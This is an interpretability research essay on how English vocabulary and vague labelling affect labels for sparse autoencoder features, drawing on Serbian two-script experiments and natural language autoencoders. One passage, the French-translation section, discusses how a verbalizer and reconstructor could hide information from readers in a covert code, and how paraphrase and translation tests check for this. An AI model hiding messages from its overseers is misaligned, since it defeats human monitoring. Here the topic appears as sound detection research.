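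Chen found another problem with OpenAI's data. The files list the texts with the strongest activity first, and a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five texts reached a correlation of 0.227 with the true activations of 400 neurons. GPT-4's predictions from the labels reached 0.160. Chen devised the rule after looking at the data, and its success doesn't mean that GPT-4 used the order of the texts. Still, if a rule can beat GPT-4's score without using the label or the content of the text, that score is a poor guide to fine differences between labels.

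Later researchers knew about the weakness of random inactive texts. EleutherAI called them "a weak signal for precision" in 2024. Paulo and colleagues cite work in which a significant fraction of labels failed to distinguish features with similar directions, but their own main scores still use random inactive texts.

A few researchers go further and write texts intended to show that a label is wrong. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, do this for features that are supposed to detect reasoning. They suspect that such features may respond to cues that merely accompany reasoning, so they insert tokens into other texts and have a language model look for counterexamples. A random recipe or court report would contain neither the cue nor the reasoning, so it couldn't show which one the feature responds to.

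### Labels that are too narrow

Random test texts hide only one kind of error, and they can still expose a label that is too narrow. For example, a feature might be active on 100 texts about green things and 100 about blue things, matching the single word that some languages have for both colours. An explainer that fell back on an English word might label it "green". About 25 of the 50 active test texts would be about blue things, and the label would be wrong about all of them, so it would score about 75% even without hard negatives.

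The same is true of a feature that matches the Korean verb *kkita*. The label "put in" is too narrow because it covers putting a cassette in its case but not a ring on a finger, and rings would turn up among the active texts. The label is also too broad because it covers putting apples in a bowl, but a random test would miss that part of the error.

So the scoring premise holds for labels that cover too much. It largely fails for labels that cover too little, unless the test uses only the strongest examples, which might all be green. If pipelines drop labels with low scores, the English word boundaries that remain will mostly be those of words broader than the feature. Light blue suits the argument best because it is an example of this kind.

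Hard negatives can fix the remaining problem, but only if some of them are about navy or another dark blue. A search for inactive texts similar to one about a clear sky may return texts about clouds, and a search based on a text about faded jeans may return texts about shirts. Without any dark blue texts among the negatives, "blue" will still score 100%. Texts that activate a dark blue feature would be ideal, but the dictionary may not have one.

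A low score is also ambiguous. According to *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, most evaluations begin with a single-sentence explanation, which makes it hard to separate the quality of the explanation from the interpretability of the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* shows eight features whose labels scored 0.6 or less, but which were active on at least 80% of newly written texts similar to those that activate them. Most such features look interpretable on inspection despite the low scores. If the label "blue" scored 75%, researchers would know that something was wrong, but they would have to look at the errors to learn that they were all dark blue.

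### "Light blue" is also English

English speakers can describe a light blue feature, as they did when they sorted colours in the Russian blues experiment. If the argument were that English *cannot* express the feature's boundary, this would refute it.

The remaining claim is about what an explainer is likely to write. A model that has learned from English speakers' writing may have picked up their habit of just saying "blue". Pointing out that a better label exists doesn't settle this claim, because it is about how often explainers would use that label.

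The objection does show that the error is easy to correct once someone has found it, since one extra word is enough. Other categories need a longer phrase. "Fit tightly together" is a fair description of *kkita*, but Russian speakers also use *goluboy* for pigeon feathers and the greyish fur of some cats. A feature with that range would need a label like "light blue, and the grey of pigeons and certain cats". An explainer seems much less likely to produce that label, particularly if few of its excerpts mention pigeons, so the existence of an English phrase is less reassuring when the phrase is long and odd.

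### Multilingual explainers and English-shaped features

The explainer is usually a multilingual model itself. GPT-4, for example, has separate categories for lighter and darker blues when it names colours in Russian. Perhaps a model like this, given excerpts that are all about *goluboy* things, would write "light blue" in English.

Knowing other languages might help an explainer place a feature's boundary, but the explainer may not use what it knows. The explainer that wrote the label about technology and troubleshooting must have been able to recognize French, yet it left French out of the label. Multilingual knowledge could also make a label too narrow, if an explainer wrote "light blue" for a feature that covers all blues because the few excerpts it saw happened to mention pale ones. One way to study how much this knowledge helps would be to compare explainers with the same general ability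 but different amounts of Russian training.

A more serious objection is that the features may already have English boundaries. If so, $p_{\text{gap}}$ is close to zero for shared features, and "blue" is the right label in every language. The evidence that models favour English words in their middle layers and output is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. Answering the objection requires measuring where features have their boundaries, because reasoning about explainers can't settle it.

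The answer could also differ between features, in which case the argument would apply to some domains and not others. A model's feature for blue might follow the English boundary, because English texts about colour are so common, while its feature for tight fit might be shaped more by Korean and by the physics of how objects fit together.

### Ordinary vagueness

The errors might also have nothing to do with English. Short descriptions are vague in every language, and an explainer that writes "blue" for light blue might be just as imprecise in Russian.

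Much of the evidence on broad labels fits this explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's neuron labels. It isn't clear, for example, whether a label about pizza "and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Other labels name a general category and then a special case, so a reader can't tell whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks.

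Labels of this kind also appear in the scoring procedure. The detection prompt from Paulo and colleagues contains a worked example with the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The example's answer marks a text about a tackle and a guard as active, but not a text about a defensive end. All three are positions other than tight end, so the label doesn't justify treating them differently, and the example gives a scorer no clear rule for where the boundary is.

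People also write vague labels. In the expert labels McCann examined, 70 features also have a note from the labeller, and 39 of those notes contain hedges such as "mostly" or "except". Some features labelled "plural nouns" have notes about algebra or scientific contexts. The experts knew about these restrictions and English has words for them, but the experts left them out of the labels. McCann expects automatic labels to be even less specific but doesn't test any in the paper.

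An explainer that is merely vague, however, should make similar mistakes whether or not English has a word for the narrower category, while one that falls back on existing words should do much better when the right word exists.

Colour offers a convenient comparison because English has an everyday word for light red, "pink", but no equally common word for light blue. Researchers could take features that are active on pink things but not on dark red ones, and features that are active on light blue things but not on dark blue ones. They would give an explainer the same number of excerpts for each and count how often it writes "red" or "blue" without qualification. The excerpts should make the shade equally clear in both cases but avoid colour words, since the explainer could simply copy "pink" from them.

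If the explainer labelled pink things "pink" but light blue things "blue", its labels would be following English vocabulary. If it also labelled pink things "red" about as often as it labelled light blue things "blue", the problem would be vague labelling, and changing the language would not be the obvious fix.

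## Testing English labels on text in other languages

Comparing labels for pink and light blue features would show whether an explainer defaults to English words, but the test texts could all be in English. Labels can also fail on text in other languages. In the study that included the "Olympic athletes" feature, Karne measured how often this happens.

### One language in two alphabets

A sentence and its translation differ in more than language. The translator chooses words with slightly different ranges of meaning, reorders them, and sometimes slightly changes what the sentence says. If a feature is active on an English sentence but not on its Serbian translation, any of these differences could be the reason.

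Testing on Serbian partly avoids this problem, because Serbs write their language in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed table converts one into the other without loss. The word for "hand", for example, is *ruka* or *рука*. A sentence has the same words, grammar and meaning in both alphabets, so a difference in meaning can't explain why a feature is active on only one version.

Researchers could also write a language such as Russian in Latin letters. Karne cites work in which converting text to Latin letters activated a largely different set of features. But such text is rare in training data, so its unfamiliarity might affect the features as much as its script does. Serbian avoids this problem because it is ordinarily written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters.

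Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of news, educational and travel texts with professional translations. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Each of these versions also has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, which makes 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked them, correcting 4% of the English ones, 9% of the Russian ones and 29% of the Serbian ones.

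### How much the active features change

For every text, Karne recorded which SAE features were active at the last token in each layer of Gemma-3-27B. The SAE for each layer had 16,384 features, of which about 22 were active on a typical text in the middle of the model. The table gives the overlap, averaged over all layers. The last column converts the overlap into the number of features two texts would share if each activated 22.

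| What changes | Texts compared | Overlap | Features in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic letters | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
| All three | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All three, and the meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

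Changing a sentence's alphabet alters fewer of its features than rephrasing it does. When script, wording and language all change, the new sentence still shares more than twice as many features with the original as an unrelated sentence does, and the overlap reaches 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The overlap between languages would probably be lower for a pair less closely related than Serbian and Russian.

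Token count seems to explain little of the remaining difference between the scripts. Cyrillic text takes more tokens than the same text in Latin letters (45 on average, compared with 39.5), but this difference accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overlap. Script had the smallest effect in Llama-3.1-8B, although all the overlaps were lower in that model.

An earlier, smaller experiment gave similar results. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared 30 sentences, their paraphrases and unrelated sentences in five Gemma-3 models. Averaged over the models, feature overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in the two scripts, 0.47 when both script and wording changed, and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while the overlap between unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. So the larger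 models' features depended less on the script and more on the content.

Karne ran both studies on the same family of models, so the second isn't an independent replication of the first. The translations came from Google Translate, and another language model checked them. The first paper describes the Latin and Cyrillic scripts as about equally frequent, but the second cites an estimate of roughly 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic. This difference affects how one explains the results for labels, which the first experiment didn't test.

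### How often labelled features miss

The second part of the later study concerns individual features and their labels. Karne first looked for features active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. The two texts have different letters, words and grammar, so a feature active on both probably responds to something in their content. Each such feature forms a pair with the sentence, so a feature active on several sentences appears in several pairs.

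The labels came from Neuronpedia, which had them for four layers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written them from the texts that activated each feature most strongly. Another language model then sorted the labels, and Karne dropped the third or so that didn't describe content alone, such as labels about punctuation or a particular script. This left 6,843 pairs.

If a label such as "Olympic athletes" is right, the feature should also be active on the other versions of the sentence. A miss is a version on which it is inactive. Let $P$ be the set of pairs in a layer, $s_c$ version $c$ of sentence $s$, and $F(s_c)$ the set of features active on it. The miss rate for that version is

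$$MR(c) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(i,s) \in P} \mathbf{1}\{i \notin F(s_c)\}$$

The results for the four layers, out of 62 in the model, were:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
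| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

In layer 53, features missed 7.3% of the English paraphrases and an average of 30.1% of the Serbian sentences. They missed 1.35 times as many sentences in Cyrillic as in Latin letters (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48), or about 480 compared with 360 across the layer's 1,392 pairs. In layer 16 there was no clear difference between the scripts.

Serbian Cyrillic is at a disadvantage to Serbian Latin on average, but not for every feature. A feature labelled "diseases and conditions" was active on a sentence about infectious diseases in English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic, but not in Serbian Latin. The average disadvantage appeared in every topic group, with ratios from 1.14 to 1.23. It appeared even in science sentences, which contain relatively few names, so the spelling of foreign names probably isn't the main cause. Gemma-3-12B had a similar ratio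 of 1.33 in its last tested layer. In Gemma-3-1B the ratio was 1.18, but features there missed more than half of the Serbian sentences.

Karne suggests that features respond most reliably to the forms of text most common in the model's training data. The miss rates fit this explanation, since they are lowest for English, followed by Russian, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic. But four forms of text in the expected order are weak evidence for a cause. Rarer text also tends to split into more tokens, which might explain the misses, and the check on token counts covered overlap but not misses. One could test Karne's explanation by training small models on different proportions of Latin and Cyrillic Serbian and checking whether Latin has the higher miss rate when Cyrillic is more common.

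### How far to trust the miss rates

The factor of four probably exaggerates the difference between English and Serbian, because Karne selected features that were active on English and Russian. Suppose half of all features are active on their concept 90% of the time in English and 60% in Serbian, while the other half have the reverse pattern. Overall, neither language has an advantage. But if we keep only pairs in which the feature is active on an English sentence, 60% of them will contain the kind of feature that works better in English. The expected miss rates are then

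$$\text{English: } 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 22\%$$

$$\text{Serbian: } 0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 28\%$$

Selection alone has produced a gap. It is much smaller than the gap in layer 53, but its size depends on numbers that anyone would have to make up.

Karne therefore treats the gap between languages as an upper bound. Selecting features on Serbian text and testing them on English would show how much of the gap remains. Russian may also be a fairer baseline than English, since most of the training text isn't in Russian either. In layer 53, features missed Serbian only about twice as often as Russian.

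The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither script was used to select the features. If anything, requiring features to be active on Russian should have favoured Cyrillic. The ratio of 1.35 is therefore more reliable than the factor of four, though less striking.

Karne checked features only at the last token of each text, which in most of these sentences is presumably a full stop. A feature for athletes might be active on the Cyrillic word for "skier" but inactive by the end of the sentence, which would count as a miss. Karne used the last token because averaging over all tokens, or taking the maximum, didn't cleanly separate related sentences from unrelated ones when measuring overlap. But a label written from texts in which the feature was active on particular words doesn't imply that the feature will still be active at the full stop. Checking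 every token of the missed sentences would show how many of the misses are real.

Some misses may also be weak responses. The SAEs in this study set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. In layer 31, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, so a 40% drop in strength would set about half of the active features to zero. A feature that responds a little less strongly to Cyrillic could look as if it doesn't respond at all.

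When one feature is inactive, a related one may be active in its place. For example, a broader feature for athletes might be active instead of the "Olympic athletes" feature, in which case the model would still represent most of the content. Karne mentions this possibility but didn't examine which features were active instead. A substitute feature would make the result less worrying as a fact about the model, but it wouldn't help someone who relies on the original feature to find texts about Olympic athletes.

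Another difficulty is that the labelled concept is often missing from the sentence. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand. In 55 of them, the label described the feature's strongest examples at least partly, but in only 35 was the labelled concept even partly present in the missed sentence. One feature labelled "historical events" was active on a sentence about a photographer who died in hospital, in every version except the Serbian Cyrillic one. The label would not lead a reader to expect activity on that sentence in any language. The feature's inactivity in Cyrillic counts as a miss, although it is arguably the result that best fits the label.

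The 60 cases are a small sample, and the researcher was the only judge and could see which script each miss came from. Because the sample includes only misses, the check doesn't show how often the concept is present when the feature does not miss, which one would need to know to correct the miss rates.

The study covers only English, Russian and Serbian, which are all Indo-European, and its tests of labels used only Gemma models. Features might miss examples more often in a distant language with little training text, but the study doesn't show how much more often.

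### Coverage failures and English words

The higher miss rate in Cyrillic is a coverage failure. It can't come from a mismatch between English and Serbian words, because the words are identical in both scripts.

The miss rate depends on when features are active, and a label only determines whether a pair stays in the sample. When Karne repeated the analysis without removing any labels, the ratios between the scripts were similar. They were also nearly the same with labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with a ratio of 1.36 in layer 53. These results suggest that the problem is in the features, but they are weak evidence about the quality of either set of labels.

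Differences in word meaning could explain some of the gap between English and Serbian, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. The Serbian word *ruka* can mean the hand or the arm, although Serbian also has a word for the hand alone. A feature for arms might be active on an English sentence about an arm wound and inactive on a Serbian one that doesn't specify which part is wounded. However, Russian also has one everyday word for both, and features missed Russian much less often.

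The study could not have found the error in the light blue example. Finding it requires hard negatives, such as sentences about navy uniforms, but the selection rule excludes these because it admits a pair only if the feature is active on the English original. Sentences about clear skies would remain, and the label "blue" fits all of them.

The hand inspection comes closer to finding boundary errors. In 25 of the 60 misses, the feature was active on an English sentence that didn't contain the labelled concept, so the label had left out something that the feature responds to. But a label like "historical events" for a sentence about a death in hospital is a poor description, and English has the words for a better one. Nothing in these cases suggests that the explainer chose a label because English lacked a word for the right category.

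### Labels for language-specific features

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports that features specific to English did not have the best labels, although one might expect them to if English labels suited English text best. The 540 language-specific features came from Llama 3.2 1B. Each was active on at least 98% of the sample texts in its language and on more than 10% of the tokens, and no other language activated it half as often.

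GPT-4.1 wrote each label from the 40 examples that activated the feature most strongly. A scorer then used the label to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature, when 50 did and 50 didn't. The table gives the average detection scores for some of the languages. A label that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall.

| Features specific to | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
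|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Chinese | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Korean | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Russian | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| German | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Average of 15 languages | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

English ranked last and German first, even though the labels and the explainer's instructions were presumably all in English. Nearly all English texts activate an English-specific feature, so almost all the inactive test texts must be in other languages, and the same holds for German. A label that merely names German would therefore get nearly every answer right, but a label for an English feature would do as well only if it mentioned English. The ranking doesn't mean that English is better for describing German than for describing itself.

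The two labels for English features that the paper prints in full don't mention English. One describes conversational fragments, filler words and hesitations, and the other the numbers, dates and punctuation of formal writing. A scorer that relied on the first could easily predict that the feature would be active on a chatty Spanish text. This would explain why the labels for English features have high recall and low precision. An explainer may well leave English out because it treats English as the default, though two examples can't establish this. That would be an English bias in labelling, but it concerns the language of the text rather than the boundaries of English words.

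Labels in other languages tended to have the opposite problem, high precision but low recall. One Thai-specific feature had a label about the word "Thailand" and related names in various languages. The feature was active on nearly all the Thai texts, whatever their subject, but sentences mentioning Thailand in languages such as Italian and German activated it most strongly. The label produced no false alarms but identified only 4 of the 50 active texts. Similarly, a Turkish-specific feature got a label about verb endings in Romance languages. As with the label about buffers, these errors occurred because the explainer was shown only the strongest examples.

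Some of the scores by language are also averages over few features. German had only 13, compared with 26 for Russian. These features mainly indicate which language a text is in, so their scores are weak evidence about labels for shared meanings such as "blue" or "athlete".

### What a boundary test would need

Karne's sentences either have the same meaning or are unrelated. A boundary test needs sentences in between, including hard negatives in English.

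The two Serbian scripts would still be useful as a control. Suppose a feature has the label "hand". Researchers could write 50 sentences about hands and 50 about arms, with enough context to make clear which is meant, and translate them into Serbian in both scripts. They would count a feature as active if it responds at any token that refers to the hand or arm. Some possible results, with invented numbers, are:

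| English: hand, arm | Serbian Latin: hand, arm | Serbian Cyrillic: hand, arm | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46, 4 | 45, 5 | 30, 3 | "Hand" is right, but coverage is poor in Cyrillic |
| 46, 44 | 45, 44 | 44, 43 | The feature covers hands and arms, so "hand" is too narrow |
| 46, 4 | 45, 42 | 44, 41 | The boundary differs between English and Serbian |

In the first case, the feature becomes less reliable in Cyrillic but still distinguishes hands from arms. A study that used only sentences about hands would detect this drop in reliability, but it would produce almost the same results for the second and third cases, in which the label is wrong in different ways.

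The second case would be the most relevant to English labels. English has no everyday word for the hand and arm together, so an explainer would have to write "hands and arms". If it wrote "hand" even though many of its examples were about arms, that would be some evidence that it had defaulted to an English word. To rule out ordinary labeling errors, researchers would need the same kind of comparison as for pink and light blue, across many categories. They would also need speakers of each language to judge which sentences the label covers, because a dictionary translation of "hand" doesn't settle whether the label includes the wrist.

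## What changes when the explanation is written in another language

Karne varied the language of the texts and kept the labels in English. A test of whether English itself causes labelling errors would instead give an explainer the same feature and the same excerpts, and have it write one label in English and another in a language such as Russian. Non-exhaustive searches of the 2026 literature found no such study, and none that trained a model to describe activations in more than one language.

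Two experiments from May 2026 come closest to testing this. In one, models explained their own decisions either in English or in the language of the input. In the other, researchers translated descriptions of activations into French and measured how much information was lost.

### Explaining a decision in English

A bank's customer might write in Hindi, while the staff who check the model's decision read an explanation in English. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations get worse when their language differs from that of the text. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B three tasks: inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), checking a claim against a passage, and classifying hate speech. The texts were in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. For each text, the model gave an answer, copied one to three excerpts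 from the input as evidence, and wrote a short explanation.

For the four languages other than English, the researchers compared explanations written in the language of the input with explanations written in English. In both cases, the input was the same and the evidence stayed in the original language.

They scored the evidence by hiding parts of the input. Let $f(x_i)$ be the model's answer to input $x_i$, and $E_i$ the evidence it copied. Comprehensiveness is the share of inputs for which hiding the evidence changes the answer:

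$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) \neq f(x_i \text{ without } E_i)\}$$

Sufficiency is the share for which the answer stays the same when the model gets only the evidence:

$$\text{Suff} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) = f(E_i \text{ alone})\}$$

In one Hindi example, the task was to judge whether "It was raining, so she took an umbrella and left the house" implies that she used an umbrella because of the rain. The model's Hindi explanation included both the rain and the umbrella, and hiding them changed its answer. Its English explanation included only the rain, and hiding that did not change the answer.

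The researchers also measured how much the model's evidence overlapped with evidence derived from human annotators. The table gives some of the results. In each cell, the first number is for explanations in the language of the input and the second is for explanations in English.

| Task, language and model | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, Hindi, Qwen | 0.719 → 0.461 | 0.253 → 0.387 | 0.417 → 0.467 |
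| Inference, Chinese, Qwen | 0.577 → 0.507 | 0.341 → 0.409 | 0.597 → 0.516 |
| Fact checking, Hindi, Qwen | 0.579 → 0.101 | 0.334 → 0.612 | 0.197 → 0.243 |
| Hate speech, Bengali, Qwen | 0.668 → 0.613 | 0.274 → 0.332 | 0.359 → 0.280 |
| Hate speech, Arabic, Llama | 0.793 → 0.779 | 0.184 → 0.201 | 0.259 → 0.265 |

Accuracy hardly changed (for Qwen on Hindi inference, it went from 0.811 to 0.806), so the models apparently processed the input equally well in both conditions. Comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose in all 24 combinations of task, language and model. The fall in comprehensiveness was statistically significant in 19 of them. That fall was tiny in some cases, such as Llama on Arabic hate speech.

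English explanations raised agreement with people in six of eight combinations for inference, six of eight for fact checking and four of eight for hate speech. The hate speech results are evenly split, although the paper's abstract says that English reduces agreement on that task.

### Is English the cause?

Asking for explanations in English lowered the evidence's comprehensiveness score and raised its sufficiency score. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that this evidence works well as a summary but has less to do with how the model reached its answer. That is a reasonable reading of the drop in comprehensiveness, but the rise in sufficiency adds little independent support. The two scores add up to between 0.71 and 1.06 in every setting, so when one falls the other nearly always rises. Good evidence should score well on both measures, and none of the evidence does. With Hindi explanations,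 Qwen's evidence for inference reproduced the model's answer only 25% of the time, which is less than random guessing among three answers would achieve.

A bigger problem is that English was the only language that ever differed from the language of the input. The experiment has no English texts with Hindi explanations, and no Hindi texts with Arabic ones. If those combinations also lowered comprehensiveness, the cause would be the mismatch and not English. The prompts for English explanations also included an extra reminder to keep the evidence in its original language, so the two conditions differed in slightly more than the language of the explanation. (Rewording the prompts in five ways made little difference on the inference task.)

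The excerpts given to an explainer are often in English, so a Russian label would be in a different language from the excerpts it describes. These results would then be a reason to expect worse labels from an explainer writing in Russian.

The researchers used a translation model, NLLB-200, to convert English test sets into the other languages, and had two bilingual annotators check 50 texts in each language. The annotators judged the meaning fully preserved in 86% of the Bengali texts and 90–92% of the others. Translation errors are unlikely to explain the main result, since both conditions used the same translations. However, a Hindi sentence translated from English will seldom depend on a distinction that English lacks.

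In one Chinese example from the hate-speech task, Llama cited a slur as evidence when it explained its answer in Chinese, but not when it explained the answer in English. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that slang and culturally specific cues are lost when the explanation is in English. They may be right, but the Chinese posts were machine-translated from English, so any such cue had already been through one translation. Posts written by Chinese speakers would be a much better test.

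Even with better texts, the experiment would still differ considerably from labelling features. The scores depend entirely on the copied evidence, so an explanation could say "blue" or "light blue" without affecting them. Each explanation also concerns one decision about one text, whereas a label has to fit every text that activates a feature. In the experiment, the requested language can change which parts of a text a model picks out as important, and the same may be true in labelling. An explainer asked for a Russian label might pick out different details in the same 40 excerpts, and someone would have to check whether they were the right ones.

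### Putting activations into words

The other experiment deals with activations directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained pairs of models, each consisting of a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer describes a single activation in up to a few hundred words, and the reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only that model's earlier layers.

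If $\mathbf{h}$ is an activation, $z$ is the text that the verbalizer $V$ writes about it, and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild it, training tries to minimize the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\mathbf{h})}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation:

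$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that reconstructing from the text is no better than always guessing the average. The pairs that Anthropic trained reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The text gets its language from an earlier stage of training, because nothing in the loss requires it to be readable, let alone English. In that stage, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, and the researchers trained both halves of the pair on these descriptions. The published instructions to Claude and the sample description are in English, but the paper doesn't state the language of the whole set. In later training, a penalty discouraged the verbalizer from moving far from the way it had learned to write.

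### The French translation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used French to check for hidden codes. The two halves of the pair train together, so they could in principle have developed such codes, for example by using paragraph order to convey something the words don't. A change that preserves the ordinary meaning would then destroy information.

The researchers paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French, and shuffled the order of their points. Each change caused only a small drop in FVE, and the drop did not grow as training went on. Compressing the descriptions to two or three sentences reduced FVE substantially, so the test can detect lost content. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) also found little sign of a code in one of the released pairs. When an unrelated model reworded a description, the reconstruction moved by only 2.1% of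 the distance to another activation's description.

Most of the information the reconstructor uses is in the ordinary meaning of the text, which translation into French preserves. This suggests that a reconstructor trained on English descriptions can also use descriptions in another language.

A French translation can't contain a distinction that the English original left out. If the verbalizer writes "blue" for an activation that represents light blue, the translation will say *bleu*, and the reconstructor gets no more information than before. This translation is easy because French, like English, has one everyday word for blue. A translator working into Russian would have to choose between *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue) without seeing the activation. Translating the explanations therefore doesn't show whether a verbalizer trained to write in French or Russian would make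 different distinctions from the start.

FVE is also too coarse to reveal a misplaced boundary. Denamganaï used the reconstructor to compare an activation's own description with descriptions of activations from other conversations. Its own description came closer to the activation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the original came closer only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases, that is about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. Replacing "light blue" with "blue" would be an even smaller change than most of these. However, Denamganaï had to treat the verbalizer's description as true. These descriptions often contain false claims, which may explain some of the reconstructor's failures.

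*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general point that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to recreate the activation, not that the text describes the activation accurately.

### Would a different starting language matter?

A verbalizer trained in another language would probably make much the same distinctions, because the loss rewards any text that helps rebuild the activation, whatever its language.

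A result from Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, makes it possible to work out how large the reward is. Suppose all activations are scaled to length one, as they are in these studies, and let $\boldsymbol{\mu}(z)$ be the average of the activations that a text $z$ might be describing. The smallest error that any reconstructor can achieve is, on average,

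$$2 - 2\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}(z) \rVert$$

In the earlier example, light blue is $(3, 2)$ and dark blue is $(3, -2)$. Scaled to length one, they are about $(0.83, 0.55)$ and $(0.83, -0.55)$. If the text contains only "blue" and the two shades are equally likely, the average is $(0.83, 0)$ and the error is about 0.34. With "light blue", the error can be zero. Training would therefore favour "light blue" over "blue", in English as much as in Russian. Ordinary label scoring with random test texts has hardly any such effect.

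The reward for naming the shade shrinks quickly if the model represents the shade only weakly. With $(3, 0.2)$ and $(3, -0.2)$, saying just "blue" lowers the reward by only about 0.004. A description has limited space, so the verbalizer might do better to use it for something else. The language could then make a difference, because either everyday Russian word for blue also indicates the shade, while English needs another word. Lek and colleagues also show that some distinctions earn no reward, because they narrow down the possible activations without changing the average.

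Some evidence suggests that training removes this kind of information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations revealed the period in which a book was written. The descriptions became much better at this early in training and then got worse, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information that helps reconstruction little with information that helps it more.

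The initial descriptions can also have a lasting influence, though not everything in them persists. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained pairs on Qwen2.5-7B and changed only the descriptions Claude wrote for the first stage. When they added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every description, later training removed it completely within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies can't help identify an activation.

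False descriptions were much more persistent. Zhang and Turner had Claude write false statements related to the text, and the resulting pair still reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal pair. At the end of training, only 0.7% of its claims about the text were true. The normal pair did better, but its share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. One possible explanation is that both pairs usually got the last word of the text right, and this accounts for most of the reconstruction.

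These results come from one fairly small model, and starting in French is a far milder change than starting with falsehoods. Still, they show that two verbalizers can have almost the same FVE while producing explanations with very different claims. If an English and a Russian verbalizer both scored 0.70, the scores would not show that their explanations divide colours in the same way. Checking that would require reading their explanations of activations for light and dark blue.

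The experiment looks feasible. Anthropic has released its training code, and Zhang and Turner have already shown how to replace the initial descriptions. Claude could write them in Russian while the rest of the procedure stayed the same. The penalty for moving away from the initial style would need to be the same in both runs.

### From activations to features

An activation contains many features at once, so a description of an activation isn't a label for a single feature. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) tried giving a verbalizer the direction of an SAE feature instead of an activation. For some features, it produced reasonable descriptions that matched the examples that activate the feature most strongly, and sometimes the feature's existing label. They warn that the trial was unscientific and that they don't know why the method sometimes works.

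One advantage of this method for the boundary problem is that the verbalizer receives no excerpts, so it can't be misled by what they leave out. But a direction doesn't fully determine a boundary either, because whether a feature is active also depends on how the SAE calculates its strength. These descriptions are also least reliable about specific details. Zhang and Turner cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which show that 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, but only 24% of claims about details. A description might therefore be reliable about "colour" but not about "light blue".

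For now, comparing labels in different languages requires testing them on texts, including hard negatives. It would be quicker to feed the reconstructor "blue", "light blue" and *goluboy* and see which result lies closest to the feature's direction, but when Lin and Chanin scored existing labels this way, the scores were almost always very bad. They suspect a flaw in the approach, perhaps that a feature's direction differs too much from the complete activations the reconstructor learned to produce.

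## What explaining in several languages could and could not find

Changing the language of a feature's label doesn't change the feature, though a better label can describe more accurately which inputs activate it.

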